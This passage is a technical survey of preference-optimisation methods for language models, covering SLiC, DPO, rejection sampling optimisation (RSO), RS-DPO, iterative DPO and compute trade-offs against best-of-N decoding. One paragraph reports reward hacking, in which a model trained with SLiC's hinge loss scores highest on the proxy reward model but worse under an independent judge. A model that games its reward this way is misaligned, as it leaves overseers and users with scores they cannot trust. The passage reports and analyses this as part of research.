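The first part is zero once the winner's log-probability exceeds the loser's by δ nats. The second part keeps the model close to a supervised example, y_sup. Liu and colleagues drop the second part because it made little difference. In their summarisation test, win rates stayed between 67.3 and 67.8 per cent for every weight λ from 0 to 500. They also write the margin as 1/γ, which turns the first part into the loss of a support vector machine, a classifier that ignores points already far enough on the correct side of the boundary.

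SLiC's original hinge loss does not include π_ref. Suppose the reference model gives a long, good summary a log-probability of −60 and a short, poor one −30. With a margin of 20 nats, SLiC requires the model to change the gap between them by 50 nats. Liu and colleagues' improved version, hinge-norm, divides each probability by the reference model's, as DPO does, so the required change is 20 nats.

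Of the two normalised losses, only the logistic one recovers π*, although *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* describes both as ways of estimating it. For a pair in which people prefer one response more than half the time, the average hinge loss is lowest at a margin of 1/γ, whether the preference is 55 or 95 per cent. The average logistic loss is lowest where the margin reproduces the actual preference probability. A model trained with the hinge loss may still write good summaries, but its probabilities won't follow the exponential formula for π*.

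### How RSO builds its pairs

RSO has six steps, given here with the settings that Liu and colleagues used:

1. Train a reward-ranking model on human comparisons. It reads a prompt with two responses, marked A and B, and outputs "A" or "B". The probability of "A" serves as the estimated chance that people prefer the response marked A.
2. Draw 64 candidate responses to each prompt from the reference model, which is a model after supervised fine-tuning.
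3. Turn the ranking model's output into a score for each candidate by comparing it with one baseline response.
4. Keep 8 of the 64 candidates by rejection sampling with β = 0.5.
5. Group the 8 into four pairs and label the winner of each with the ranking model.
6. Fit the logistic or the hinge loss to the labelled pairs, with γ = 0.05 in place of β.

The third step is needed because rejection sampling requires a score for each response, while the ranking model only compares pairs. If ρ is the estimated probability that a candidate beats a baseline response drawn at random from the reference model, the candidate's score is log[ρ/(1−ρ)], the logarithm of its odds. This inverts the Bradley–Terry formula with the baseline's reward set to zero. If preferences followed Bradley–Terry exactly, a different baseline would shift all scores equally, which would not affect rejection sampling because it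 uses only score differences. A trained ranking model does not guarantee this equal shift. Its accuracy on held-out human comparisons was 73 per cent for summaries and 70 per cent for dialogue, and each score rests on a single comparison. Liu and colleagues note that one could combine the results of all n² comparisons among n responses, but leave this to future work.

The acceptance probability is exp((r − r_max)/β), as in exact rejection sampling. At β = 0.5, it equals the square of the ratio of the candidate's odds to the best candidate's odds. The table shows four candidates of different quality.

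| Chance of beating the baseline | Score | Acceptance in the first pass | Acceptance once the best is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | 1 | – |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.025 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.003 | 0.012 |

RSO sets r_max to the highest score among the candidates still in the pool. On each pass, it accepts or rejects each candidate at random, then removes the accepted ones and recomputes the maximum. The best remaining candidate always has an acceptance probability of 1, so every pass keeps at least one response, which exact rejection sampling does not guarantee, and eight passes are always enough to collect eight.

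However, the kept responses are not independent draws from π*. If the four candidates in the table were the whole pool, independent sampling from their reweighted distribution would return the best one 80 per cent of the time, but RSO can return it only once because it removes each response after accepting it. Removal makes sense because a pair of identical responses provides no training signal, but it shifts the data towards weaker responses. The algorithm also stores candidates by their text, so a response that appears ten times among the 64 counts only once. This hardly matters for long summaries, but for short answers it would discard information about the reference model's probabilities.

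Liu and colleagues prove that the method samples from the target distribution as the number of candidates goes to infinity. When it selects 8 responses from 64 candidates, the result is a compromise between sampling from the target and taking the best responses. The temperature β moves the method between the top-k version of best-of-N and ordinary sampling. As β goes to zero, each pass accepts only the top candidate, so the result is the best 8 of 64. As β goes to infinity, the first pass accepts every candidate it considers, so the result is 8 ordinary samples from the reference model.

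### Results on summaries and dialogue

The main experiments used T5-large, a language model with 770 million parameters, and a ranking model based on T5-XXL, with 11 billion. The two tasks were summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, which includes 93,000 human preferences, and writing helpful replies in Anthropic's AnthropicHH dialogue dataset. Liu and colleagues compared three sources of pairs: the original human comparisons, pairs sampled from the reference model and labelled by the ranking model, and RSO's pairs.

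The table shows how often the trained model's output beat the supervised target text. "Proxy" is the ranking model used in training. "Gold" is a stronger reward model, trained on the same data. "AutoSxS" is a PaLM 2-L language model that judges each comparison eight times, with the order of the responses reversed in four of those times. All rows use DPO's logistic loss.

| Task | Source of pairs | Proxy | Gold | AutoSxS |
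|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Human comparisons (DPO) | 84.35% | 76.09% | 67.72% |
| | Reference model | 88.63% | 78.14% | 69.02% |
| | RSO | 92.37% | 82.22% | 71.86% |
| AnthropicHH | Human comparisons (DPO) | 51.63% | 36.13% | 24.01% |
| | Reference model | 85.09% | 58.65% | 39.56% |
| | RSO | 86.94% | 59.15% | 40.98% |

RSO scored highest on every measure, but rejection sampling's share of the gain differed greatly between datasets. On AnthropicHH, replacing human pairs with the reference model's own responses added 15.6 points of AutoSxS, and rejection sampling added another 1.4. On TL;DR, the replacement added 1.3 points and rejection sampling added 2.8. Replacing the human pairs also introduces an 11-billion-parameter ranking model to train a policy one-fourteenth its size, so part of the gain from that step may come from the larger model's more accurate rankings.

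With the larger T5-XXL policy, the AutoSxS score on TL;DR was 85.03 per cent with human pairs (DPO), 85.66 with reference-model pairs, and 86.01 with RSO. On AnthropicHH, the scores were 52.80, 66.79 and 70.26. The paper reports RSO's improvements over DPO as relative gains of 1.1 and 33.1 per cent. In percentage points, RSO gained 1.0 on TL;DR and 17.5 on AnthropicHH, of which rejection sampling contributed 0.35 and 3.5.

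Human raters judged rejection sampling more favorably. For each item, three raters saw three outputs side by side, one for each source of training pairs, rated each output from 1 to 5 and chose the best. The figures below are again for the logistic loss.

| Task | Source of pairs | Chosen as best | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Human comparisons | 21% | 3.84 |
| | Reference model | 10% | 3.74 |
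| | RSO | 48% | 4.02 |
| AnthropicHH | Human comparisons | 15% | 3.04 |
| | Reference model | 22% | 3.21 |
| | RSO | 31% | 3.37 |

On TL;DR, the raters and the automatic judge both ranked RSO best, but the raters preferred the model trained on human pairs to the one trained on reference-model pairs, while the judge ranked those two the other way around. Results with the hinge-norm loss were nearly the same. These results are the strongest evidence that the choice of responses matters, and that the gain comes from more than a second round of labels from the ranking model.

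With RSO pairs on TL;DR, SLiC's original hinge loss had the highest proxy and gold win rates of any setting, 93.36 and 84.40 per cent, but it scored 69.26 on AutoSxS, lower than both normalised losses. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking. The gold win rate didn't reveal it, probably because the gold and proxy models were trained on the same comparisons.

Two forms of filtered fine-tuning served as further baselines. RAFT, which trains on the best candidate, reached an AutoSxS of 53.77 on TL;DR and 24.99 on AnthropicHH. ReST, which trains on all candidates above a threshold, reached 34.36 and 15.58. Both ran for one round, as RSO did, although they are designed to be repeated. The comparison shows that training on pairs makes better use of one batch of samples than training on winners alone, but it gives little evidence of how well RAFT or ReST would perform over several rounds.

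RSO's advantage also carried over to a new task. Liu and colleagues further trained the Reddit summariser on prompts from CNN and Daily Mail articles, using a ranking model trained only on Reddit preferences. With the logistic loss, the AutoSxS score was 37.36 for human pairs, 38.63 for reference-model pairs and 39.71 for RSO. With hinge-norm, the scores were 33.91, 40.63 and 42.18.

Liu and colleagues did not run PPO because, they say, they lacked expertise in it and DPO had already proved a competitive alternative. All of these results come from models that are small by current standards and are best read as evidence about the mechanism.

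### A tournament does almost as well

RSO draws 64 candidate responses and discards 56, so Liu and colleagues tested whether training on all 64 would work better. They formed pairs in two ways. The first pairs each response once, which gives n/2 pairs from n responses. The second is a knockout tournament that pairs the winners again until one is left, which gives n − 1 pairs. The table shows the results on TL;DR.

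| Responses used | Pairing | Pairs per prompt | Proxy | AutoSxS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 from the reference model | Once | 4 | 88.63% | 68.51% |
| 8 from the reference model | Tournament | 7 | 90.69% | 68.57% |
| 64 from the reference model | Once | 32 | 88.91% | 68.84% |
| 64 from the reference model | Tournament | 63 | 91.14% | 71.08% |
| 8 kept by RSO | Once | 4 | 92.37% | 71.86% |
| 8 kept by RSO | Tournament | 7 | 93.35% | 71.69% |

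Using eight times as many ordinary pairs added almost nothing. The full tournament added 2.6 points and came within 0.8 points of RSO without any rejection sampling. Like RSO, it compares good responses with other good responses, because its later rounds contain only winners. This suggests that the gains come from comparisons near the top of the ranking, and that following π* is one of several ways to get them.

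The 0.8-point lead is also uncertain. The AutoSxS figures have no confidence intervals, and the figure for the 8-sample reference setting is 68.51 here but 69.02 in the paper's main results, even though the proxy scores are identical. RSO has a practical advantage over the tournament because it needs 4 training pairs per prompt instead of 63.

### Does maximum likelihood need pairs from the target?

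The paper justifies rejection sampling on statistical grounds, arguing that the maximum likelihood estimate of π* requires preference pairs sampled from π*, whereas DPO uses human preference pairs sampled from other models and SLiC uses pairs sampled from the reference model. RSO's pairs are the closest available approximation to pairs sampled from π*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites RSO as a principled account of how rejection sampling relates to other preference methods.

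The argument as stated is wrong. Maximum likelihood for DPO models the label of a pair given its two responses, and the Bradley–Terry formula for that label doesn't depend on how the responses are distributed, as Liu and colleagues say themselves. Similarly, fitting a logistic regression of disease on age doesn't require a sample with the population's age distribution. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists this independence as one of DPO's advantages, because it allows training on another model's responses.

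Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that if preferences follow Bradley–Terry, π* minimises the DPO loss for any distribution of pairs. But it may not be the only minimiser, because the loss doesn't constrain the probabilities of responses that never appear. Suppose every pair in the four-response example contains only A and B. At β = 1, training can learn that B should be 1.63 times as likely as A, but the loss doesn't determine the total probability of C and D or how it is divided between them. For the minimiser to be unique, the pairs must also connect the responses. If A is compared only with B, and C only with D, all four responses appear, but the loss doesn't determine how probability is split between the two groups.

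With unlimited data, a model that can represent any distribution, and preferences that fit the formula, any connected set of pairs covering all responses would work as well as RSO's. The measured gain must therefore come from at least one of these conditions failing, and all three fail in practice.

Finite data are the simplest case. Two independent draws from the example's reference model produce one C and one D only 1.5 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for two draws from the target at β = 1. In 1,000 pairs, this raises the number of direct comparisons between C and D from about 15 to 189 and lowers the standard error of their estimated reward difference from 0.58 to 0.16. The target's pairs are correspondingly worse for comparing A with B, but that comparison matters less for a model that will seldom produce either.

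Training also runs for a finite number of steps. Kim and colleagues show that a small gradient step changes a response's score in proportion to how often the response appears, multiplied by the gap between its true win rate and the one the model implies. The model starts as π_ref, so it initially implies a 50 per cent win rate for every response. The table applies this result to D.

| Pairs drawn from | D's share of responses | D's true win rate | Share × excess over 50% |
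|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.05 | 88% | 0.019 |
| Target at β = 2 | 0.138 | 81% | 0.043 |
| Target at β = 1 | 0.293 | 73% | 0.068 |
| Target at β = 0.5 | 0.649 | 60% | 0.062 |
| Limit β → 0 | 1 | 50% | 0 |

Pairs sampled from the target give D a signal more than three times stronger than pairs sampled from the reference model. If β is too small, though, most pairs compare D with itself, and the signal disappears.

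In RSO's ablation on TL;DR, Liu and colleagues tried β values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and 0.5 was best. They interpret β as a measure of trust in the reward model, with a larger value protecting against its errors. But they scored this ablation only with the proxy, the same ranking model they used to choose and label the pairs, so its errors would not show up in the scores. If protection were the only benefit of a larger β, β = 0 should have scored highest. The better explanation may be that the top 8 of 64 candidates, which β = 0 selects, are too alike to make informative pairs.

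The theorem treats each response separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. When Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair, the winner and a response similar to it became more likely, while the loser became less likely. When they trained on many pairs at once, many winners became less likely. This common side effect of DPO is called likelihood displacement, and they attribute it partly to similarities in meaning between responses.

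If the model cannot represent π*, the choice of pairs matters even with unlimited data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs an example in which a policy ranking three responses is too restricted to fit all the preferences. Depending on how often each pair appears, DPO moves the policy in the right direction, in the wrong direction, or not at all. The preferences in the example follow Bradley–Terry exactly, and every response appears in the data, so wide coverage alone doesn't prevent the failure.

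Real preferences may not follow Bradley–Terry either. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and RSO's pairwise ranking model can reproduce such cycles. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies DPO under general preferences and proves that each way of sampling pairs gives DPO a single optimum, provided that every response can be sampled. At that optimum, each response's win rate under the model equals its true win rate, averaged over the responses it is paired with. If Bradley–Terry holds, the two win rates also match for every individual pair. Otherwise, changing how pairs are sampled changes the optimum.

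These results are reasons to concentrate comparisons on responses that the trained model will produce, but none of them shows that π* is the best source of pairs. The weaker principle also covers the tournament.

### The distribution sampled and the distribution learned

RSO is described as sampling candidates from π_ref, which its acceptance rule requires, but Liu and colleagues sampled them at a temperature of 0.7 and allowed only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. If the reference model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.7 changes them to 0.88 and 0.12, and these changes compound over a whole summary. A response with even one token outside the top 40 can never appear. The accepted responses therefore approximate a reweighted version of this narrower distribution rather than π*. The logistic loss is still valid because it can use pairs from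 any source, but that also removes the paper's reason for sampling from π*.

The mismatch between β and γ has larger consequences. DPO uses one temperature, while RSO samples at β = 0.5 and trains with γ = 0.05. Fitting the Bradley–Terry probabilities with γ in the loss requires

log[ π_θ(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ] − log[ π_θ(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ] = ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ) / γ

This is the target distribution for a temperature of 0.05 rather than 0.5. A lead of one point, or a 73 per cent preference, now requires a difference of 20 nats. In the four-response example, RSO would sample D 65 per cent of the time, but a perfectly trained model would make D more than a hundred million times as likely as C. If the response with the higher win probability under the ranking model is always labelled the winner, the loss has no finite optimum, because widening the gap always lowers the loss.

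Training stops long before it reaches such a point. Liu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest win rate according to the ranking model, and chose γ = 0.05 because it gave a better proxy win rate than 0.005 or 0.5. The final distribution thus depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the stopping rule as much as on β. They report win rates and human ratings but do not estimate the divergence between the trained model and π*. Their results are therefore evidence that RSO produces better responses, but do not show whether the trained model matches π*, the distribution RSO samples from.

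### Which KL divergence DPO minimises

*Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu et al., 2024) argues that DPO, unlike reinforcement learning, minimises the forward KL, so an imperfect model trained with DPO gives too much probability to poor responses that lie between good ones.

The proof concerns a generalised DPO loss, computed on K responses drawn from the reference model and weighted in proportion to exp(r/β). Training uses cross-entropy to match the ratios π_θ/π_ref to these weights. As K goes to infinity, the gradient of this loss becomes the gradient of the forward KL. Ordinary DPO is the case K = 2 with a hard label for the winner, where the limit doesn't apply, so the claim describes the generalised loss more exactly than DPO itself.

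The derivation also assumes samples from the reference model, which RSO replaces with approximate samples from π*. Repeating it with samples from π* gives a forward KL between the target at temperature β/2 and the model's distribution multiplied by exp(r/β) and renormalised. These two distributions are equal when π_θ is π*, so the ideal solution stays the same. For an imperfect model, errors among high-reward responses count for more, which could plausibly explain why RSO's pairs help. The derivation still needs many responses per prompt, so it is only a guide to what happens with pairs.

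Ji and colleagues' efficient exact optimization (EXO) reverses the arguments of the divergence. It computes the same two sets of weights over K samples but minimises KL(model's weights, reward's weights). As K grows, its gradient approaches that of the KL-penalised reward objective, without the noisy updates of reinforcement learning. For human-labelled pairs, EXO replaces the hard label with probabilities of 1 − ε and ε, because the reverse KL would otherwise be infinite.

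The experiments tested the method on the TL;DR summarization dataset with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with the starting model's summaries and with those that human annotators had preferred.

| Method | Wins against starting model | Wins against human-preferred summary |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, human pairs | 57.0% | 30.5% |
| EXO, human pairs | 83.0% | 55.0% |
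| DPO, reward model | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| PPO | 77.0% | 52.0% |
| EXO, reward model | 88.5% | 64.0% |
| Best-of-128 | 83.5% | 60.0% |

DPO with a reward model is the nearest equivalent to RSO's reference-model pairs, and it trailed PPO by 7 and 11 points. The lack of a PPO baseline in the RSO paper therefore matters, though Ji and colleagues did not test pairs chosen by rejection sampling. In a separate test on film reviews, the generalised DPO loss performed better when K rose to 4 but worse at K = 8, while EXO kept converging. Ji and colleagues take this as a sign of the forward KL's tendency to spread. EXO and DPO used the same hyperparameters in the main comparison, which may have suited one better than the other.

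Ji and colleagues call best-of-N an upper bound for exploiting the starting model, so a trained model that beats best-of-128 also needs an explanation. Under their own reward model, best-of-128 beats the starting model 99.3 per cent of the time and EXO beats it 97.3 per cent of the time, so the order depends on the judge.

### Pairs with a large gap in reward

*RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024), from Amazon, combines the same elements more simply. It draws 16 responses to each prompt from the supervised model and scores each with an ordinary reward model. It keeps every pair of responses for which σ((r₁ − r₂)/τ) exceeds a threshold η. With τ = 1, a threshold of 0.85 means the first response must score at least 1.73 points higher than the second. It then trains on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss.

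The method selects responses for contrast, while RSO selects them for quality and often pairs two good ones. Despite its name, the method has no random acceptance step and is not designed to sample from π*. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers out of 10. AlpacaEval measures wins against an older OpenAI model on 300 questions, with a standard error of about 2.5 points.

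| Training | Examples | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model only | 9,000 | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of 16 | 10,300 | 4.84 | 60.2% |
| DPO, original pairs | 10,300 | 5.26 | 65.3% |
| PPO | 10,300 | 5.22 | 69.2% |
| DPO, best against worst of 16 | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5% |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.90 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8% |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.85 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2% |
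| RS-DPO, η = 0.80 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7% |

Pairing the best response with the worst gives most of RS-DPO's improvement over the original pairs, and at the two higher thresholds RS-DPO's lead over this rule on AlpacaEval is within the margin of error. RS-DPO still led the other methods on MT-Bench when Khaki and colleagues cut its pairs down to the number of prompts, so extra data don't fully explain the remaining gain.

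The RS-DPO paper also claims that its method is robust to the quality of the reward model and consistently beats PPO. The results are less consistent on a second set of prompts, from WebGPT. With η = 0.80, RS-DPO scored 72.9 per cent on AlpacaEval with a weaker reward model and 67.6 per cent with a stronger one, below PPO's 69.8 per cent with the same stronger model. A stronger reward model spreads its scores more widely, so the same threshold admits more than twice as many pairs. The threshold therefore needs retuning for each reward model, as β does in RSO.

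Khaki and colleagues didn't run RSO, so there is no direct comparison of selecting for contrast with selecting for quality. The two selection rules are nearly opposite, yet both beat human pairs. This suggests that the gain comes from training on the model's own responses with labels from a reward model, which both methods do.

*Ada-RS* (2026) brings back random acceptance of pairs, for models that can either reason at length before answering or answer at once. It samples equal numbers of both kinds of response, scores them, accepts or rejects candidate pairs at random, and trains with DPO plus a term that keeps the chosen response likely. It also applies a similar filter to the samples of a reinforcement learning method, without changing its loss, so that updates concentrate on responses that are both correct and concise.

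### Fresh pairs during training

RSO generates all its pairs before training, so as the model improves, the pairs no longer match the distribution of its responses. Online and iterative DPO instead generate new responses from the current model, label them, and train again. If the model after one round follows the target distribution at some β, sampling directly from it produces the responses that RSO would have to get by rejecting most of the reference model's samples.

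Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) give a theoretical basis for this approach in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. They argue that a fixed dataset would need to cover the whole space of prompts and responses, which is impossible in practice, and they prove guarantees for methods that collect new preferences during training. They report that their iterative version of DPO beat both DPO and RSO. Their aligned model, trained from a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, won 34.79 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.

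For settings without new human labels, "Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization" proposes rejection sampling in several steps. In the four-response example, sampling the target at β = 0.5 directly from the reference model takes 13 draws per accepted sample. Sampling at β = 1 first takes 5.9 draws, and if a model then learns that distribution and becomes the proposal, the second stage takes only 2.2. Staged sampling therefore takes the sum of the two stages' draws rather than their product, but each stage requires another round of training and passes its errors to the next.

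Iterative methods handle the reference model differently. Xiong and colleagues keep the original reference model in the loss throughout, so every round has the same target. The online procedure that Kim and colleagues analyse replaces it with the latest model each round, which progressively lowers the effective β, as in repeated filtered fine-tuning. Some of the improvement from extra rounds may therefore come from optimizing more strongly for reward rather than from fresher data.

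Later work mostly supports training on fresh responses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) reports that DPO on the current model's own samples beat DPO on fixed data and improved steadily, while existing methods can get worse with more iterations. It also describes an alternative more like RSO, in which part of the data can be prepared before training by using an optimal experimental design to choose the most informative comparisons. This approach is guaranteed to converge in two rounds under the paper's assumptions. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) acknowledges the evidence that online learning often does better, but argues that fixed datasets remain worth studying, particularly with losses other than DPO's.

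Rejection sampling can also come after preference training. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) combines several trained models into one distribution that favours a response only if all of them give it a reasonable weight. No single network represents this distribution, so the method draws candidate responses from a proposal distribution and rejects some of them. A 99 per cent chance of accepting a response requires 4.6 divided by the total weight the models share. That is about 9 draws when the total is 0.5 and 460 when it is 0.01, so prompts on which the models disagree take the longest to answer.

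## What each route costs, and when training pays for itself

Best-of-N requires N generations and N reward calls for every answer. Training takes a fixed amount of compute, T, after which each answer requires one generation. Which uses less compute overall depends mainly on how many answers the model will give before the training becomes obsolete.

### The break-even point

Let c be the cost of generating one response and scoring it. After A answers, best-of-N has cost A × N × c, while training has cost T + A × c. The two are equal when

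A = T / ((N − 1)c)

The true figure is slightly lower because a trained model's answers don't need scoring. For exact rejection sampling, M replaces N, where M is the average number of draws per accepted sample.

Suppose a developer makes training data by drawing 64 responses to each of 100,000 prompts, or 6.4 million generations. If the alternative is best-of-16, each answer from the trained model saves 15 generations, so the savings match the generations used for training data after about 427,000 answers. A service that handles ten million prompts a day reaches that number in about an hour. Someone who plans 256 attempts at proving each of 500 theorems needs only 128,000 generations, so sampling without training is the better choice.

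Gradient steps add to T. As a rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it. If training uses 8 of the 64 responses, each pass through the data adds the equivalent of 24 generations per prompt. Computing the reference model's probabilities adds another 8, but only once. With three passes, T rises from 6.4 to 14.4 million generations, and the break-even point against best-of-16 rises to 960,000 answers.

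The N in the formula should be the N at which best-of-N matches the trained model's quality, which may be well below the N the model was trained to imitate. In Amini and colleagues' experiments, for instance, the trained models fell short of best-of-N.

| The trained model is as good as | Answers to repay the samples | Answers to repay samples and three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 6.4 million | 14.4 million |
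| Best-of-4 | 2.1 million | 4.8 million |
| Best-of-16 | 427,000 | 960,000 |
| Best-of-64 | 102,000 | 229,000 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 6,400 | 14,400 |

A developer who trains towards best-of-16 and gets the quality of best-of-4 therefore waits five times as long to recover the cost.

The developer has to repeat training after changing either the reward model or the underlying model, and each time the new model must produce 427,000 answers before it has saved as many samples as training used. At 50,000 prompts a day, that takes eight and a half days. A developer who revises the reward model every week never reaches that point, while one who keeps the same reward model for six months saves about 21 times as many samples as training used.

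### Latency, memory and shared prompts

The break-even formula includes the amount of computation but not how long the user waits. Best-of-N can generate responses in parallel, so a user waits little longer for sixteen than for one, as long as they all fit in memory. Each unfinished response takes up memory because the model stores intermediate results for every token and reuses them to produce the next one.

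Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, found that a single H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold 120 responses at once. Best-of-480 needs either four such GPUs or four rounds on one, which takes four times as long. They say practical values of N range from 4 to 128, but matching the best trained models may require an N between 1,000 and 60,000. At N = 1,000, training on the samples in the example above saves as much compute as it uses after a few thousand answers.

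When prompts are long, sampling takes less compute than the formula suggests, because a server can process the prompt once and share the stored results among all the draws. If the prompt has 9,000 tokens, each answer has 1,000, and every token counts as equal work, best-of-16 processes 160,000 tokens without sharing and 25,000 with it. The shared total is only two and a half times that of a single answer. Leaving aside scoring and gradient steps, the break-even point rises only from 427,000 answers to 487,000, because sharing also reduces the developer's work when sampling for training.

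### What RSO costs

*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* gives a formula for how many generations and reward calls each method needs per prompt. The table applies this formula with RSO's settings of 64 candidates and 8 kept responses.

| Method | Generations per prompt | Reward calls per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DPO or SLiC on human pairs | 0 | 0 |
| SLiC on the reference model's own responses | 8 | 7 |
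| RAFT | 64 | 63 |
| ReST | 64 | 63 |
| RSO | 64 | 67 |

Of RSO's 67 reward calls, 63 are comparisons with the baseline response and 4 label the final pairs. The methods with zeros still need human comparisons, as RSO does.

PPO is missing from the table because it keeps generating throughout training. It also needs four networks: the model in training, the reference model, the reward model and a value model that predicts future reward. Liu and colleagues count one network for RSO, since the ranking model has finished its work before training begins. (The loss also needs the reference model's probabilities, which a developer can compute in advance.)

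Sampling and ranking reportedly took less than 10 per cent of total training time, because each prompt needs sampling only once, even if training makes several passes, and the ranking model outputs a single token. Sampling and ranking can also run in parallel across many servers, while gradient steps must run one after another.

Running time is a poor guide to the amount of computation here. The ranking model has about 14 times as many parameters as the smaller policy and reads two responses per call, so 67 calls take roughly as much arithmetic as 1,900 generations by the policy, even without counting the prompt. The 64 generations take little computation by comparison, as do the gradient steps, which are equivalent to 24 generations per pass. Ranking can still finish quickly, because a model reads existing text much faster than it writes new text and many machines can share the job.

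Training is more attractive when the reward model takes a lot of compute to run, because best-of-16 must score 16 responses for every answer, while the trained model answers without scoring any. If scoring a response takes 30 times as much compute as generating it, training breaks even after about 417,000 answers instead of 960,000, counting three passes of training.

### Stopping when a good answer appears

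Best-of-N draws its sixteenth response even if the second was excellent. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat the decision to keep drawing as an economic problem. Each draw has a price k, in units of reward, and the aim is to maximise the best reward found minus the total price. When the reward distribution is known, the optimal rule is to stop at the first response that reaches a threshold τ, which solves

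E[ max(0, r − τ) ] = k

At this threshold, the expected gain from one more draw exactly covers its price.

In the four-response example with a penalty of 0.1 per draw, the threshold τ is 1.75. The rule stops at the first C or D, which takes five draws on average and gives a mean reward of 2.25, or 1.75 after subtracting the penalties. The best fixed number of draws is N = 6, which gives a mean of only 1.39 after penalties. If the penalty falls to 0.02 per draw, τ rises to 2.6 and it becomes worth waiting for D.

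A developer doesn't know the reward distribution of a new prompt, so Kalayci and colleagues estimate the threshold from the responses drawn so far and stop once the best reward exceeds a cautious upper bound on that threshold. Because reward scales differ so much between prompts, they measure each response against the estimated 99th percentile for its own prompt. On two datasets of instructions and dialogue, the method matched the reward of fixed best-of-N with 15 to 35 per cent fewer generations.

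That saving is modest, and it can slow down responses. Draws that depend on earlier results have to run one after another, so a user may wait for five generations in a row, while best-of-6 run in parallel would take little longer than one. Drawing in small batches shortens the wait but gives up some of the saving. *BEACON* (2025) describes a Bayesian stopping rule with a batched version and also applies the rule to producing preference data, where no user is waiting for each answer.

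### Dropping weak responses early

Sun and colleagues' speculative rejection saves computation by stopping weak responses early. It starts far more responses than the GPU could finish. When memory is nearly full, the reward model scores the unfinished responses, and the algorithm drops a fixed share of them, such as the lower-scoring half. The rest continue until memory fills again, and the highest-scoring finished response becomes the answer.

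The method depends on early scores predicting final ones. Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 responses to one prompt with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored them after 256 tokens and again at the end. Using the early score of the eventual best response as a cut-off, and stopping every response below it, would have saved 85.5 per cent of the tokens. But nobody knows that cut-off in advance, and a response with a low early score may still finish with a high one.

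With Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, speculative rejection on one GPU matched the reward that best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach, at similar latency. The comparison somewhat favors speculative rejection, which ran on a purpose-built system that managed memory more efficiently than the standard library used for best-of-N. In a separate test that used the generated text's own probability as the reward, the speculative rejection paper attributes part of a 77-fold speedup on Mistral-7B to an inefficiency in that library.

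GPT-4-Turbo also compared the answers with those of best-of-120, adjusting for length. The table gives win rates.

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-240 | 60.1% | 50.3% | 52.9% |
| Best-of-3,840 | 77.2% | 57.9% | 54.0% |
| Speculative rejection | 73.3% | 77.9% | 58.8% |

On Llama-3-8B, speculative rejection beats best-of-3,840 by 20 points. That gap is too large for a method that only approximates best-of-N with less compute, so scoring unfinished text must also change which responses are selected, apparently for the better in this case.

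The last column matters more for choosing between sampling and training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has already had preference training, and drawing 32 times as many samples wins only 54 per cent of comparisons, where 50 would mean no improvement. Speculative rejection also gained less on this model, partly because the model's shorter responses filled memory more slowly and triggered fewer rounds of rejection. So the benefit of heavy sampling measured on a model without preference training doesn't carry over to one that has had it.

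### Accepting a response piece by piece

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, apply the accept-or-reject step to short segments. A segment ends when the model becomes unsure about the next token, which tends to happen where a new unit of meaning begins. The reward model scores the text so far, and the algorithm accepts the new segment with probability

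exp( (r − τ) / β )

capped at 1, where the threshold τ rises as the response gets longer. A rejection discards one segment of at most about 32 tokens and leaves the accepted text in place.

This method is better understood as a low-compute search for high reward than as an exact sampler from π*. It would sample exactly if the score of an unfinished text were β log ψ, where ψ is the average of exp(r/β) over possible completions, and if the threshold τ were never too low. Li and colleagues argue that an ordinary reward model, applied to complete segments, approximates the average final reward. But that average is close to β log ψ only when rewards vary little compared with β. Their threshold is also too low for many segments, because it is set to an expected average that those segments exceed.

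The cost was measured on responses of up to 128 tokens. A model call here means one pass through either the language model or the reward model.

| Method | Calls per response, Llama-7B | Minutes per 100 responses, Llama-7B | Calls per response, Mistral-7B | Minutes per 100 responses, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 2,580 | 234.7 | 2,580 | 236.7 |
| Rejection sampling of whole responses | 2,574 | 224.3 | 1,694 | 176.4 |
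| TreeBoN | 902 | 96.2 | 625 | 63.4 |
| Cascade reward sampling | 873 | 75.8 | 576 | 48.4 |

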